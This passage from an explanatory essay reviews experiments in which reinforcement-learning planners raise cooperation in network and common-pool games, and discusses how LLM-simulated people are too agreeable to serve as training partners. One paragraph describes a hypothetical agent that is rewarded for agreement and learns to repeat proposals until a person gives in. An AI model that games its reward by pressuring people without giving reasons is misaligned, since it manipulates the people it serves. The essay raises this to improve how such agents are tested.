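McKee and colleagues trained a *social planner* that recommends connections instead of dividing money. Sixteen people form a network, and in each round they each decide whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. The planner can then suggest that two people connect or separate, but they can refuse.

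The simulated players for this game followed simple formulas, in which a player's probability of cooperating depended on its general disposition, how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated. McKee and colleagues fitted these formulas to records of people playing without the trained planner. The planner's reward depended on the money the players accumulated and the quality of its recommendations.

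| What happened to the connections | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|
| They stayed fixed | 42.8% |
| The planner made random suggestions | 57.0% |
| The planner separated cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| The trained planner made suggestions | 77.7% |

Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start and increased only in groups with the trained planner. That planner was tested with 13 groups of people, and each of the other conditions had 11 to 13 groups.

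The planner that separated the two kinds of players used a strategy from Shirado and Christakis, whose bots had raised cooperation to 79.4% in their own experiment. The strategy did much worse here, perhaps because the experiments differed, so this result doesn't show that the trained planner is always better.

The trained planner broke up connections among *defectors* (the players who didn't cooperate) and moved them into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Early in the game, it suggested many new links between defectors and cooperators. Defectors still earned more than cooperators on average, so they can't have changed their behaviour simply because cooperation paid better. The researchers suspect that fairness and conformity played a part.

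They then summarised the planner's recommendations in a table of probabilities. For instance, the chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector separate rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. A much simpler planner that followed this table worked about as well in 14 new groups. Cooperation collapsed when people were connected as densely as possible, regardless of their behaviour. Together these tests explain the planner's success fairly convincingly, which is rare for a trained neural network.

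### Keeping a common pool alive

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment, a game in which four players depend on a shared pool of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, an agent gives them units from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. The pool gains 1.4 units for each one returned, up to a maximum of 200, and the game ends if the pool runs out.

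If the agent hands out all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 of them to refill the pool, because 143 × 1.4 ≈ 200. They can keep the other 57 each round. If they keep everything, they get 200 units once and nothing afterwards.

The agent's reward was the total amount the players kept over the whole game, a utilitarian sum with no weight on equality. Koster and colleagues trained the agent with neural networks that imitated the people who had played several hundred earlier games, then compared it with three fixed rules in 160 new groups.

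Equal shares usually led to rapid collapse, since players could keep their units without getting less in the next round. When the agent gave units in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of the games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players in the game in 30% of groups.

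With the trained agent, players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule and divided it more equally. The agent gave generously to everyone when the pool was full and favoured reliable players when the pool ran low. It also excluded people who returned nothing, typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer to encourage them to start returning again.

Koster and colleagues turned the main idea into a formula. Write R for the size of the pool and w for the portion that the players share equally, with the rest going to them in proportion to what they last returned:

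w = (R / 200)²²

The high exponent makes the rule strict until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives 50 units if the pool holds 200, about 15 if it holds 190, and less than a tenth of a unit if it holds 150. Smaller exponents let people back in too early, when the pool could not give them enough to participate properly.

In a second experiment, this rule did as well as the agent and led to less inequality. The researchers then trained a new agent with updated simulated players and compared it with the rule in 80 groups each. The new agent's groups kept more in total, but it was spread less equally among the players. Players found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again.

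This could mean that a reward for total earnings left out something the players cared about. But players with the rule had read an explanation of how it worked, while players with the agent had read only that it aimed to earn everybody as much as possible, so some of the preference may be for the explanation. Giving both groups equally vague descriptions, or explaining the agent's behavior as fully as the rule's, would help separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rule itself.

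*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the idea to networks where players draw on several overlapping local pools. Its planner takes account of how many connections each player has, and the researchers again reduced what it learned to simpler rules. But the simulated players tend to copy others who earn more and aren't modeled on people, and the planner hasn't been tested with a human group. In the voting experiment, the agent trained with rational players failed, which is a reason to test this planner with people before relying on its rules.

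### Simulated people who rarely say no

The planners worked when tested with people largely because the simulated players were accurate. In the common-pool game, the simulations correctly predicted earnings, inequality and how long the pool would last, even under the new formula, which none of the recorded games had used. This game was relatively easy to simulate because each player makes only one numerical choice per round, and the researchers had hundreds of games to learn from. People in a conversation can respond in far more ways, and good records of conversations are scarce (PITCH, the benchmark for timing, has 35).

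Developers can avoid this shortage by using language models to simulate people, but the models don't imitate them very well. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that simulated group conversations contain significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than human ones, and more words about reasoning and goals. The researchers interpret this as an aversion to conflict. Word counts are a crude measure, because a person can object without saying "no", but the result fits the earlier finding that simulated Dungeons & Dragons groups were more cohesive than real ones.

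*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) also reports that simulated conversations differ substantially from human ones in how speakers contradict themselves or fail to cooperate. Most available recordings of human conversations come from government meetings and debates, so the gap may be smaller among friends planning a trip.

Agreeable partners would be a particular problem for negotiation training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues' models reached agreement in about 91% of cases before training, usually after two or three rounds. Two people with opposite views on who should get a ventilator seem unlikely to settle so easily. An agent trained with such partners gets little practice with somebody who refuses, changes their mind or loses patience.

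Training can also magnify a small error in the simulation, because it reinforces whatever earns a reward. If simulated friends tend to give in when they hear a proposal a second time, an agent rewarded for agreement will learn to repeat its proposals. This looks like good negotiation in the simulation, but it would pressure Hanne to change her answer without giving her a reason to.

Developers could look for such errors before they train an agent by recording real groups with several facilitators, fitting the simulated people to some of these conversations, and checking whether they predict what happened in the others. Koster and colleagues checked their common-pool players this way. A check on conversations would have to cover how often people object, fall silent or go back on an agreement, as well as what the group decides.

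### Partners the agent has never met

Even accurate simulated people wouldn't prepare an agent for every partner, since others in a group may also use agents. Self-play prepares an agent poorly for working with these other agents because all the participants in self-play share the same habits. For example, groups of Gemini players often missed their savings target after a Qwen player replaced one of them.

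The tests of the two methods that use self-play don't show how serious this problem is. Jiang and colleagues paired their SOTOPIA model with its own untrained version, a different but closely related partner. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that training a model only with itself may limit the strategies it encounters, and name larger groups and mixtures of models as future work. A stricter test would use partners, as well as scenarios, that the agent hadn't seen in training. A developer could train the agent with some models and a few agents scripted to be disruptive, test it with models from other companies, and only then put it in a group of people.

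People also change their behavior as they get to know an agent. In a final experiment, Koster and colleagues had 80 new groups play three common-pool games in a row, some with the retrained agent and some with the proportional rule. Players' total earnings rose from the first game to the third with the agent and fell with the rule. Familiarity helped here, but people may also learn to exploit an agent. For example, Imran might notice that the assistant gives way to whoever objects last and save his objections for the end.

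Koster and colleagues partly allowed for such changes when they retrained their agent. They added records from 453 more groups, some of which had played with the first agent or the new formula, so the new simulated players reflected how people behave under a good planner. The developer of a group chat assistant could similarly collect conversations after its release and retrain it, but would need permission from everyone in the chat, including members who never wanted the assistant there.
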